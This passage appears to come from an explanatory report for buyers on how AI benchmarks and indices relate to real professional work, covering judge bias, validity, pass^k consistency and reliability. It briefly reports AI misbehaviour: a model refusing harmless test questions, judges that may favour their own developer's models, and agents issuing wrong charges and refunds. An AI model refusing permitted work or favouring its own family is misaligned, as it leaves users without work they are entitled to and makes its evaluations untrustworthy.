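The first results varied widely by model. The GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on the academic questions, because they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool-use test, compared with 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it. A buyer who picks an open-weight model for its index score and then rents it from the cheapest host may get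 worse performance than the index measured.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* bases each host's 95% confidence interval on the variation between repeated runs. The long-document test has only 25 questions, and in November the company raised the number of runs from 10 to 25, which cuts the error from random variation between runs by about 37%. Repeated runs suit this index because it measures only whether a host reproduces the same model on the same questions. It can't show that two hosts will do equally well on other documents.

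Hosts can also change their setup at any time, so a buyer should check the date of each result. By December, the chart of hosts on the company's page for GLM-5.3-Flash included only those with an accuracy of at least 90%. A buyer can use the same cutoff.

### Fallback models and estimated scores

Claude Fable 5.1 topped version 4.1.1 with a score of 66, which Artificial Analysis labels "max with fallback" in its September comparison. A fallback is a second model that answers when the first does not, for instance because a safety filter has blocked the request, so the score reflects both models.

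If a model solves 70% of the tasks it accepts but declines 5% of all tasks, it scores 66.5% on its own. If a fallback model solves half of the declined tasks, the pair scores 69%. Both scores are accurate, but a customer who doesn't turn on the fallback will get the lower one. The difference will be larger for a company whose work often triggers the filters, such as a security firm or a biology laboratory.

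A composite score may include estimates of missing results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos' method of estimating them had a median error of 4.6 points. On a component with a weight of 15%, an error of that size changes the total by about 0.7 points, which is enough to reverse a close ranking. A buyer should treat a model as untested on any component whose score is estimated.

### Model judges

Model judges help grade AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 60% of the Intelligence Index. A judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which would favor models from the same developer.

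For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis reduces this risk with panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One judge decides each comparison, and the company divides the comparisons evenly among the three. For the pass-or-fail checklist, the same judge grades a given item for every model, so no model gets a more lenient judge on that item than its rivals.

A panel can't remove the bias completely. Suppose each judge picks its own family's work 60% of the time when two submissions are equally good. When a Claude model competes with a GPT model, the biases of the Claude and GPT judges cancel out. But when a Claude model competes with Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing offsets the Claude judge's bias, because no Kimi model is on the panel. The Claude model would win about 53% of those comparisons, an advantage of about 23 Elo points. That equals less than 0.2 index points, but it would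 count against every developer without a judge on the panel. With a Claude model as the only judge, the advantage would be about 70 Elo points, or half an index point.

The other four components, which carry 45% of the index, each use one judge, always a small OpenAI model (GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna). HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience leave less room for bias because the judge only checks an answer against a reference. On GDP.pdf the judge doesn't know which model wrote the answer, though it could still favor a familiar style. FrontierCode also uses ordinary software tests, which aren't subject to judge bias.

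On GDP.pdf, simple mistakes by a judge may matter more than favoritism, because the all-pass rule magnifies them. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a task with 13 criteria has a 12% chance of failing. A model that should score 33% would then score about 29%, which would lower its index score by 0.2 points.

New judges also change old scores. In August, Artificial Analysis made GPT-5.6 Luna the judge for version 4.1.1 because it agreed well with human graders, and scores rose slightly overall. Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, close to the three-point threshold for a meaningful lead. In November, Artificial Analysis regraded every model on CritPt for version 5.0.1, after the test's authors had improved the grading. That may be why Claude Opus 5.5 went from 58 in October to 59 three weeks later.

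## From test tasks to work in a profession

A publisher can make a score more precise by adding tasks and repeating runs, but that does not make the tasks more like the buyer's work. A physics test with ten thousand questions would have a tiny margin of error, but a law firm would learn almost nothing from it about how well a model handles contracts. The firm needs a reason to believe that models that do well on the test will also do well on the job. Testing specialists call this the question of validity.

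### What makes a test valid for a job

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as how strongly a score supports a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. Validity therefore depends on the claim. Good results on a set of lease questions, for example, are strong evidence that a model can find the right clause in a lease, but weak evidence that it can do a firm's legal work.

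*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) breaks this kind of reasoning into parts, using terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Suppose a property manager reads that a model passed 33% of its attempts on GDP.pdf, the test of questions about long documents, and concludes that it would get about a third of the company's lease questions right. The pass rate is the data and the forecast is the claim. To connect them, the manager needs a warrant, which is a reason to think that the test's questions, documents and grading resemble the company's. The warrant in turn needs backing, such as a trial on 30 of the company's own questions. Here the warrant is weak, because only about ten of the 100 GDP.pdf tasks concern real estate, and Surge AI kept only questions that leading models had got wrong.

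Truong and Koyejo favor the psychologist Denny Borsboom's strict definition, under which a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause the differences in scores. A buyer doesn't need to meet this standard. A law firm can use a test that has reliably predicted which drafts its lawyers accept, even without knowing why. But a prediction with no known cause may fail when developers change how they train their models.

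Agreement between tests is another kind of evidence. Kearns explains that tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The second condition is hard to meet because one general factor explains so much of the variation in models' scores. A legal test that ranks models exactly as a physics test does may be measuring general ability and nothing specific to law.

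Most benchmarks in the research literature differ greatly from paid work. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Questions taken from an easily available source can also mislead. The review gives the example of the AIME mathematics exam, which people sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict how well the model handles the awkward numbers in real accounts.

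### The tests closest to paid work

The newer tests are much closer to paid work. These five, all run by Artificial Analysis, have public results from late 2026:

| Test | Tasks | What the model can use | Grading | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 reports, spreadsheets and presentations | Supplied files and a code tool, no internet | Model judges, with checklists and head-to-head comparisons | 1811 Elo, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (December) |
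| GDPval-AA v2.1 | 220 tasks from 44 occupations | Reference files, code and web search | Model judges, head-to-head | 1866 Elo, Claude Opus 5.5 (November) |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows across simulated business apps | The apps' programming interfaces | Automatic checks of the apps' final state | 78%, Gemini 4 Argon (October) |
| GDP.pdf | 100 questions about professional documents | The document only | Model judge with a checklist | 33.4%, Gemini 4 Neon (November) |
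| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | A command line | Software tests, and a model judge with a checklist | 46%, Claude Opus 5.5 (October) |

The two Elo ratings are on different scales, so 1866 is not a better result than 1811.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes four business projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. The model gets material an employee would have, such as Slack exports, interview transcripts and board papers, and has to find requirements scattered across the files. This is a realistic imitation of office work. But because the headline result is an Elo rating, a reader can't tell from a score of 1811 whether a demanding manager would accept most of the reports or hardly any.

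The combined rating can also hide differences that clients would notice. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported in July that the model had the highest overall AA-Briefcase rating, 1720, under the test's first rating method. Its analysis rating was 2016, but its presentation rating was 1628, behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 1666. A consultancy that redoes every slide should care mostly about the analysis rating. A firm that sends the slides straight to clients might have preferred GPT-5.6 Sol.

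Grading is a weak point of AA-Briefcase. According to Artificial Analysis, the judges who apply the checklists see the submitted work but not the source files behind it. Their instructions are to check whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, and not to fail it because they cannot open the source. A careful manager would open the cited page, but under this grading a report could pass with a real-looking citation that does not support its claim, unless the checklist contains the correct fact.

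*GDPval*, the OpenAI study that supplied the tasks in GDPval-AA, compared models with professionals, which AA-Briefcase does not do. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected the tasks from people with an average of 14 years' experience in their occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compared the models' work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time.

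Artificial Analysis leaves the professionals' work out of its version of the test. Its judges compare models only with each other, and it fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. This makes the test much cheaper, since each expert comparison took more than an hour, but buyers can no longer see how a model's work compares with a professional's.

Replacing experts with model judges may not lose much accuracy. The automatic grader that OpenAI trained for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Since professionals often disagree about which piece of work is better, no grader could match all of them. Artificial Analysis uses different judges, so the 66% does not directly apply to them.

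Grading is simpler for AutomationBench, because a program can check whether the right data ended up in the right place. In one example from *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The model has to look up the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled, and post a summary with both meetings' IDs to a Slack channel. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which sells software for automating such workflows. They used AI models to write tasks based on patterns in real customers' workflows, then made the tasks harder by adding irrelevant records and misleading names. On a separate set of simple workflows without these additions, even the small model Claude Haiku scored 97%.

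In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.9% on Zapier's own version of the test and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6%, but Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. Two models with nearly equal scores could therefore produce very different results on a company's particular workflows.

Grading for FrontierCode, the software test, is meant to reflect whether a project's maintainers would accept a change into the project. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reported that more than 20 maintainers took part in the first edition, in June 2026, and that each task took 40 hours of effort. Maintainers divided their requirements into blocking ones, which a change must meet to avoid rejection, and lesser ones, which affect only the score.

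The best result was 46% of the available marks. Attempts earn marks only if they clear every blocking check, and none can earn more than full marks, so the share that cleared every check must be at least 46% and is probably higher. Some of the lost marks were for flaws that a maintainer would have tolerated.

Artificial Analysis also runs APEX-Agents-AA, a set of 452 professional-services tasks that involve working across several applications, and Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test. Neither counts toward the Intelligence Index.

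### How strict scoring changes the result

Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* gives an example of how a small mistake can fail an answer under the all-pass rule. Gemini 3.5 Flash was asked which forms of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, are linked to a particular gene. Its answer met 10 of the 11 criteria but failed because it listed a related condition as a separate form of the disease. A specialist might correct that in a minute, but a patient might not notice it.

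Surge AI has published two scores for each of 11 earlier models, the share of answers that met every criterion and the average share of criteria met. The last column here is a calculation from those two figures:

| Model | All criteria met | Average share of criteria met | Average share met in failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 76.8% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23% | 76.9% | 70% |
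| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 73.0% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12% | 69.1% | 65% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2% | 51.0% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are less than four points apart on the lenient score, but GPT-5.5 is fully right nearly twice as often on the strict score. The two models' failed answers are about equally good, so almost all the difference comes from how often they get everything right. A model with a strict score of 33% would probably meet about 80% of the criteria on average, based on the trend among these models.

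If GPT-5.5 had an independent 76.8% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all 13 criteria on a typical task only about 3% of the time. The actual figure was 25%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some of its answers. This helps a buyer who can tell which kinds of question cause trouble, because the model may be dependable on the rest.

Which score to use depends on what happens to the answer. If an expert will check and correct every draft, the average share of criteria met is a better guide to how much correction the drafts will need. If the answer goes straight to a customer, the strict score is the right one. Both scores weight all criteria equally, while FrontierCode separates blocking requirements from lesser ones, which is closer to how a reviewer thinks.

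Zapier's own version of AutomationBench, unlike Artificial Analysis's, gives no partial credit, because businesses do not want half-finished workflows. This difference explains part of the gap between Zapier's 9.9% in April and Artificial Analysis's 78% in October. Newer models explain another part, and the published scores do not separate the two. Because the 78% includes partial credit, it does not mean that nearly four in five workflows ran correctly from start to finish.

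Another reason for the low strict scores in *GDP.pdf* is that Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a serious mistake on it. In one question, the model must list the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, and a footnote changes Mastercard's date, which takes it off the list. In another, exclusions deep in an insurance policy reverse the apparent answer. These traps are realistic, but not all document work involves them, and Garre and colleagues acknowledge that the pass rates describe deliberately difficult tasks, not professional document work as a whole.

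A test made up of hard questions can overstate the difference a buyer would see between two models. Suppose 90% of a firm's questions are easy ones that every good model answers correctly, and the other 10% are like those in GDP.pdf. A model that passes 33% of the hard questions would get 93.3% of the firm's questions right, and a model that passes 25% would get 92.5%. The eight-point gap on the test shrinks to less than one point at the firm. If the firm uses the model only for disputed insurance claims, where the exclusions usually decide the matter, the gap might stay close to eight points.

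How GDP.pdf is run seems to matter little for the strongest models. Surge AI's *GDP.pdf Leaderboard*, which uses the original PDFs and a different judge, gave Muse Wonder Full 33.2% in November, and Artificial Analysis gave it 33%. GPT-6.1 Sol led Surge AI's leaderboard with 35%. These gaps are well within the test's standard error, so neither model has a clear lead.

### Indices for particular professions

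Buyers who want an index for their own profession can use Artificial Analysis's six Capability Indexes, which cover finance and accounting, strategy and operations, law, healthcare, engineering, and economics. Artificial Analysis weights each component by how often the ability it tests appears in real tasks in the field, using a classification of work activities similar to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do.

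The Legal Index shows how this works in practice:

| Component | Weight | What Artificial Analysis uses it to represent | What the tasks are |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 30% | Recall of statutes, doctrines and procedure | Factual questions with short answers |
| AA-Briefcase | 25% | Managing cases, drafting and research | The four business projects, none of them legal |
| HLE-Diamond | 15% | Interpreting statutes and weighing conflicting authorities | Hard academic questions |
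| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 15% | Not inventing cases or statutes | Factual questions with short answers |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | Reading contracts and case law | Document questions from ten fields, about a tenth of them legal |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Client support and office workflows | Workflows in sales, finance, support and similar departments |

No component of the Legal Index requires the model to draft a contract, a brief or a letter to a client, so two models could have the same score even if one drafted contracts far better. The part meant to represent legal drafting consists of projects on subjects such as banking operations. A model that writes a good product plan may also write a good contract, but the index contains no evidence of that.

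Artificial Analysis already has a test much closer to legal work. Its *AI Model Evaluations* describes Harvey LAB-AA, which the company built with Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. The test has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three model judges grade each document against a checklist, and a document gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every criterion. The judges also check the work against the source documents, which the checklist judges for AA-Briefcase don't do. Artificial Analysis publishes the results but leaves them out of the Legal Index.

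There are reasonable arguments for leaving out law-specific tests such as Harvey LAB-AA. It has 120 tasks spread over 24 areas, an average of five per area, so it gives little evidence of how well a model handles maritime law, for example. It is also made with a company that sells legal AI and has a commercial interest in which models look good at law. Using the same tests for several professions keeps the cost down, and lawyers spend a lot of time on ordinary office work.

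But these arguments do not explain why healthcare is treated differently. The Healthcare & Medical Index gives 15% of its weight to a test of long, fragmented patient records that has only 60 questions. A legal test twice that size could have a similar place in the Legal Index. The finance index has the same gap, since Artificial Analysis runs a separate test of the spreadsheet questions that business analysts face but gives it no weight in that index.

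Counting activities has its own limits. A lawyer may spend most of the week reading documents and answering email, and only an hour on the clause that decides whether a deal goes ahead. Weights based on frequency work well for a firm that will use the model for everything in the usual proportions, but much less well for one that wants help only with difficult drafting. Frequency also determines only how much weight an ability gets. Someone still has to choose a test that represents the ability, and the Legal Index is weakest at this step.

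Indices for different professions also overlap substantially. The Legal Index and the Finance & Accounting Index share at least 65 percentage points of weight on the same tests, excluding the knowledge questions, which presumably cover law in one and business in the other. A model that leads one will therefore usually do well on the other.

The Legal Index is still a better starting point for a law firm than the general Intelligence Index. It drops the coding and physics tests and raises the weight on avoiding fabrication from 5% to 15%. A firm could use it to shortlist models, then read the Harvey LAB-AA results before choosing one.

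### From passing a test to accepted work

The best direct evidence about whether test results carry over to accepted work comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and its standard grader runs software tests on each proposed fix. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written fixes as they would any other contribution. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

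Reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the software tests. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some of the rejected fixes were merely untidy or did not follow the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem.

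METR notes that the models had one attempt at each fix, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work, and it thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. The newest model METR examined was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the study provides little evidence about how many fixes from a late-2026 model a maintainer would accept. It does show that a score based only on software tests can be far higher than the share of work a reviewer would accept.

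The test scores correctly predicted some differences between models. Of the 95 bug reports in the study, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, and the maintainers also accepted many more of the newer model's fixes. The test scores were less informative about models that scored similarly. GPT-5 passed on 61 reports and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but the reviewers found GPT-5's code quality much worse than that of the Anthropic models. A team that had to maintain the code for years would have had a clear reason to prefer Claude, but could not have learned this from the test scores.

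METR also found that acceptance rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is much weaker, because its standard error was 5.5 points and the difference became too small to distinguish from chance when METR counted only models that had been the best when they were released.

Working with a model also differs from receiving its finished work. In an earlier study, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models of early 2025 could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by themselves. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown a little less surprising. A developer who has to understand and repair a plausible but flawed fix may spend longer than it would have taken to write one.

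A low acceptance rate can still save time if checking is quick. Patwardhan and colleagues examined a scenario in which an expert tries the model first and does the task by hand if the result is unsatisfactory. If the work takes *H* hours by hand, checking takes *R* hours and the expert accepts a share *w* of the model's work, the average time per task is

*R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

GDPval's tasks take an average of seven hours by hand. If checking the model's work takes one hour and the expert accepts it 47.6% of the time, the expert would spend about 4.7 hours per task, a third less than before. With one hour of checking, the model saves time at any acceptance rate above one in seven. But if checking takes four hours, because the expert has to trace every figure back to its source, the same model adds an average of about 40 minutes per task. The 47.6% figure is only a stand-in for *w*, because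 preferring the model's work in a blind comparison is not quite the same as accepting it.

GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase both imitate office work in the same harness, but with different tasks. Twelve model configurations appear in the top 15 of both Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* and the AA-Briefcase leaderboard, and the two tests put 70% of the pairs among them in the same order. Kimi K3.1 Pro was one of those whose rank differed, placing third on GDPval-AA and twelfth on AA-Briefcase. The tests agree well enough to help a buyer choose a shortlist, but neither includes a client who might refuse the work, so their agreement doesn't show that a real client would accept it.

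### What the tests leave out

The tests use data and systems prepared for them. AutomationBench simulates 47 apps with fictional records and no logins. A real company may have old customer records with missing fields, software that only it uses, and permissions that stop an assistant from opening many folders. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need proprietary software, personal information, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication between people, which would rule out most of the work in a hospital's billing department.

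Requests in the tests are also unusually clear. GDPval's instructions contain all the background the model needs, and performance fell when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of it. A manager might write "can you update the forecast before Thursday?" and expect a colleague to know which forecast and which figures. A company whose staff write like that should test the model on their actual messages.

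A good colleague would ask which forecast the manager meant, but the models in these tests cannot ask. The AA-Briefcase prompt tells the model that it cannot interact with the user and should note its assumptions when it submits the work. A model that would have asked a sensible question has to guess, so the test may underrate it relative to a model that never asks, which might be a worse assistant in practice.

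Some tests also cover only part of the job. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test based on workbooks, grades the model's final message and ignores any file it creates. This separates understanding a spreadsheet from producing one, which helps diagnose where a model fails. But an accountant who needs a corrected workbook would have to check separately whether the formulas still work.

These tests are mostly in English. Artificial Analysis has a separate multilingual test, but it is multiple-choice, with about 400 questions in each of 16 languages, and Dutch and Polish are not among them. Choosing one of four answers in German is far easier than writing a German tax letter that a client would accept.

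Long projects are the hardest thing to imitate in a test. AA-Briefcase's projects run for several simulated weeks, with up to five tasks a week, but the model starts each task afresh, without seeing its earlier submissions. In later weeks it may instead receive reference documents that are the same for every model. This makes the comparison fairer, because an early failure does not spoil later tasks. But in a real project, a wrong market estimate from the first week would remain in the final presentation unless somebody noticed it.

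These omissions bias the scores in both directions. Clean data, complete instructions and fresh starts make the tests easier than real work, while deliberately difficult questions, a single attempt and no chance to ask for help make them harder. Buyers therefore cannot treat a score as either a minimum or a maximum for the share of a model's work that their own staff would accept.

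## Average success and dependable success

To decide how to use a model, a buyer needs to know more than the exact share of its work that staff would accept. Suppose an insurer tries two models on letters to claimants, and its reviewers accept 80% of the letters from each. One model fails on the same fifth of cases every time, such as claims involving two policies. The other fails at random, so it may handle a case well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. The insurer would have to supervise the two models very differently.

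### Repeating the same task

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k repeated attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed it in *τ-bench* (2024), which tests a model as a customer service agent. An older measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where tests can identify the successful attempt, but it doesn't suit customer service, where a customer who gets the wrong refund isn't helped if other attempts would have succeeded.

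For the insurer's two models, pass^k looks like this:

| Attempts at each case (k) | Model that fails the same fifth | Model that fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 8 | 80% | 17% |

Real models fall between the two columns. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks and on all eight attempts for 25% of the tasks. If its failures had been purely random, the second figure would have been 2%. On a newer retail test, the model in *LOGIGEN* (2026) succeeded on 81.6% of single attempts and on all four attempts for 56.1% of the tasks, compared with the 44% that random failures would have given.

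Testers often run a task more than k times and estimate pass^k from the results. If a model succeeds on five of six attempts, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them leave out the failed attempt. Its estimated pass^4 on that task is about 33%, although its average is 83%.

The model that fails on the same cases is usually easier to deploy. The insurer can send claims with two policies to a person and let the model write the other letters with little checking. The model that fails at random could get any letter wrong, so somebody has to read them all.

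This advantage depends on recognizing the difficult cases in advance, and it disappears if checking takes little effort. With a perfect check and up to three attempts per letter, the random model would produce a good letter 99.2% of the time, while the other would stay at 80%. Running the random model twice and comparing the results would also expose many of its mistakes, but a model that always fails on the same cases may give the same wrong answer twice. Its failures also repeatedly affect the same claimants, who may complain or sue.

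An index score does not show whether a model succeeds dependably or only on average. None of the nine components of the Intelligence Index uses pass^k, even though Artificial Analysis runs several of them three or five times. The company does use pass^k on AA-AnalystAgent, a separate set of 80 business analysis questions, where a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly on all five attempts.

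Consistency can also vary with the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, sorts its tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, divert or stop. GLM-5.3-Flash was erratic on the "stop" tasks and steadier on the "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts. Failures like these recur, so a retry is unlikely to fix them.

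A buyer who has results from repeated runs can sort tasks into those the model always, sometimes or never solves, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does. Tasks in the first group can go to the model, those in the second need checks and retries, and those in the third need a person or another model.

### Why long jobs fail more often

A long job succeeds only if many steps in a row succeed. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, it will succeed at a ten-step job about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a twenty-step job about 36% of the time. To succeed at the ten-step job 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

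The 60% figure assumes that errors are independent. Up to 95% of jobs would succeed if the errors all fell in the same few jobs, but only 50% would if no job contained more than one error. GPT-5.5's mistakes on GDP.pdf, for example, were concentrated in some of its answers.

Checking each step and retrying once can recover most of the loss, provided the check is good. These figures assume that the retry also succeeds 95% of the time:

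| What happens after each step | Ten-step jobs that succeed |
|---|---|
| No check | 60% |
| A check that catches half of the errors | 77% |
| A check that catches 90% of the errors | 93% |
| A check that catches every error | 98% |
| A check that catches every error, when half of the errors recur on every attempt | 77% |

In the last row, where the model has a blind spot, even a perfect check is no better than one that misses half of the errors, because retries keep failing in the same place. The company then needs somewhere else to send the step.

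It is simpler to check only the finished job and start again if it is wrong. Up to three attempts would raise the success rate to 94%, but each job would take almost 16 steps on average, compared with 10.5 when a perfect check follows every step. Restarting also does not undo any emails or payments the failed attempt has already sent.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured consistency on questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but should be equally hard.

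The researchers kept only the original questions that at least three of four people solved with pen and paper. The models answered every question six times without tools. The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times.

| Model and effort | One attempt | Four attempts at the same question | All 16 attempts at a family |
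|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, extra high | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, extra high | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

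The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one attempt but averaged 86% on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29 points behind when all 16 attempts had to be correct. Claude Fable 5.2, which led all three publishers' indices in November, came ninth of 18.

GPT-6.2 Astra behaves much like the insurer's first model. It solved 97.9% of the questions at least once in four attempts and 97.5% on all four, so its result on a given question almost never changes between attempts. GPT-6 Luna solved 85.4% at least once but only 60.9% on all four, so many of its failures are on questions it sometimes gets right.

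Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the best ones solve nearly every family at least once in 16 attempts. That conclusion is too generous, since a model counts as able to solve a family even if it solves one variant and always fails the other three. In their own breakdown, about half of the lost score, and almost all of it for GPT-6.2 Astra, comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

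The failures would be hard to plan around. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had only one failed question out of four, so a correct count of the keys in one photograph is weak evidence that the next count will be right. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and hardly any failed the other three. A company that uses one model to check another will probably miss some of these errors.

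Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, far more than faulty reasoning. Raising the effort setting helped much less with images than with text. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 42 points higher at high effort than at low effort on mathematics and symbol tasks, but only 3 points higher on vision. An insurer that sends the model photographs of damaged cars should therefore not expect a higher effort setting to fix the model's mistakes.

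Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer these harmless questions in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its strict score by 4.4 points. A refusal is less dangerous than a wrong answer, but it still stops an unattended workflow.

The researchers chose questions that had already made at least one model fail, so the 86% doesn't predict performance on everyday questions. They also didn't test whether people are consistent. People got 91% of the final original questions right on one attempt, and if their slips were random, a person would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Google's Gemini models generated most of the pictures and graded the answers, but two OpenAI models came first, so the results show no obvious favoritism.

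### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at agents that carry out tasks with tools. The researchers, from Princeton, borrowed ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers measure reliability separately from average performance. They defined twelve metrics in four groups:

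| Group | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task | Low in all models, and small models were often as consistent as large ones |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats | Most models coped with faults, but rewording still hurt many |
| Predictability | The model rated its own confidence after each task | Confidence matched average success better in recent models, but did not always separate right answers from wrong ones |
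| Safety | A model judge looked for broken rules and rated how serious they were | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and on 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. It left out the other 24 tasks in that part of τ-bench because they contained errors. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on customer service and barely at all on GAIA.

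Part of this result may come from how the researchers measured consistency. If a model solves a task on a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

This measure gives 1 to a task the model always solves or always fails, and 0 to one it solves half the time. Over many runs, the insurer's first model would score 1 and the second 0.36. But a model that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times in five drops from 1 to 0.36, even though it has become more useful. The researchers wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy, and this one meets that goal. Pass^k is better for a buyer because it rewards only repeated success. The same improvement raises pass^5 from 0 to 33%.

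The newest models in the study, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, date from mid-2026, and later models have improved quickly on Humanity's First Exam. Claude Fable 5.1 had a strict score of 49.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The exam consists of short questions answered without tools, so these gains do not prove that agents have become more dependable on long jobs, but they suggest that slow progress is not inevitable.

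Buyers need more reliability when no one checks the output before it takes effect. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to a person but an unacceptable replacement for one. For example, a programmer can catch a bad code change before accepting it, but a chatbot can issue a wrong refund before anyone reviews it.

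### Guessing and declining

On a factual question, a model can also say that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Artificial Analysis test of whether models do this when they should. The model has no documents or search tool, and is told to answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

A grader puts each answer into one of four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong, while an answer that admits uncertainty counts as declining. As a formula, the hallucination rate is

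wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

Correct answers don't appear in this formula, so the rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong. To get that share, a buyer has to multiply:

share of all answers that are wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

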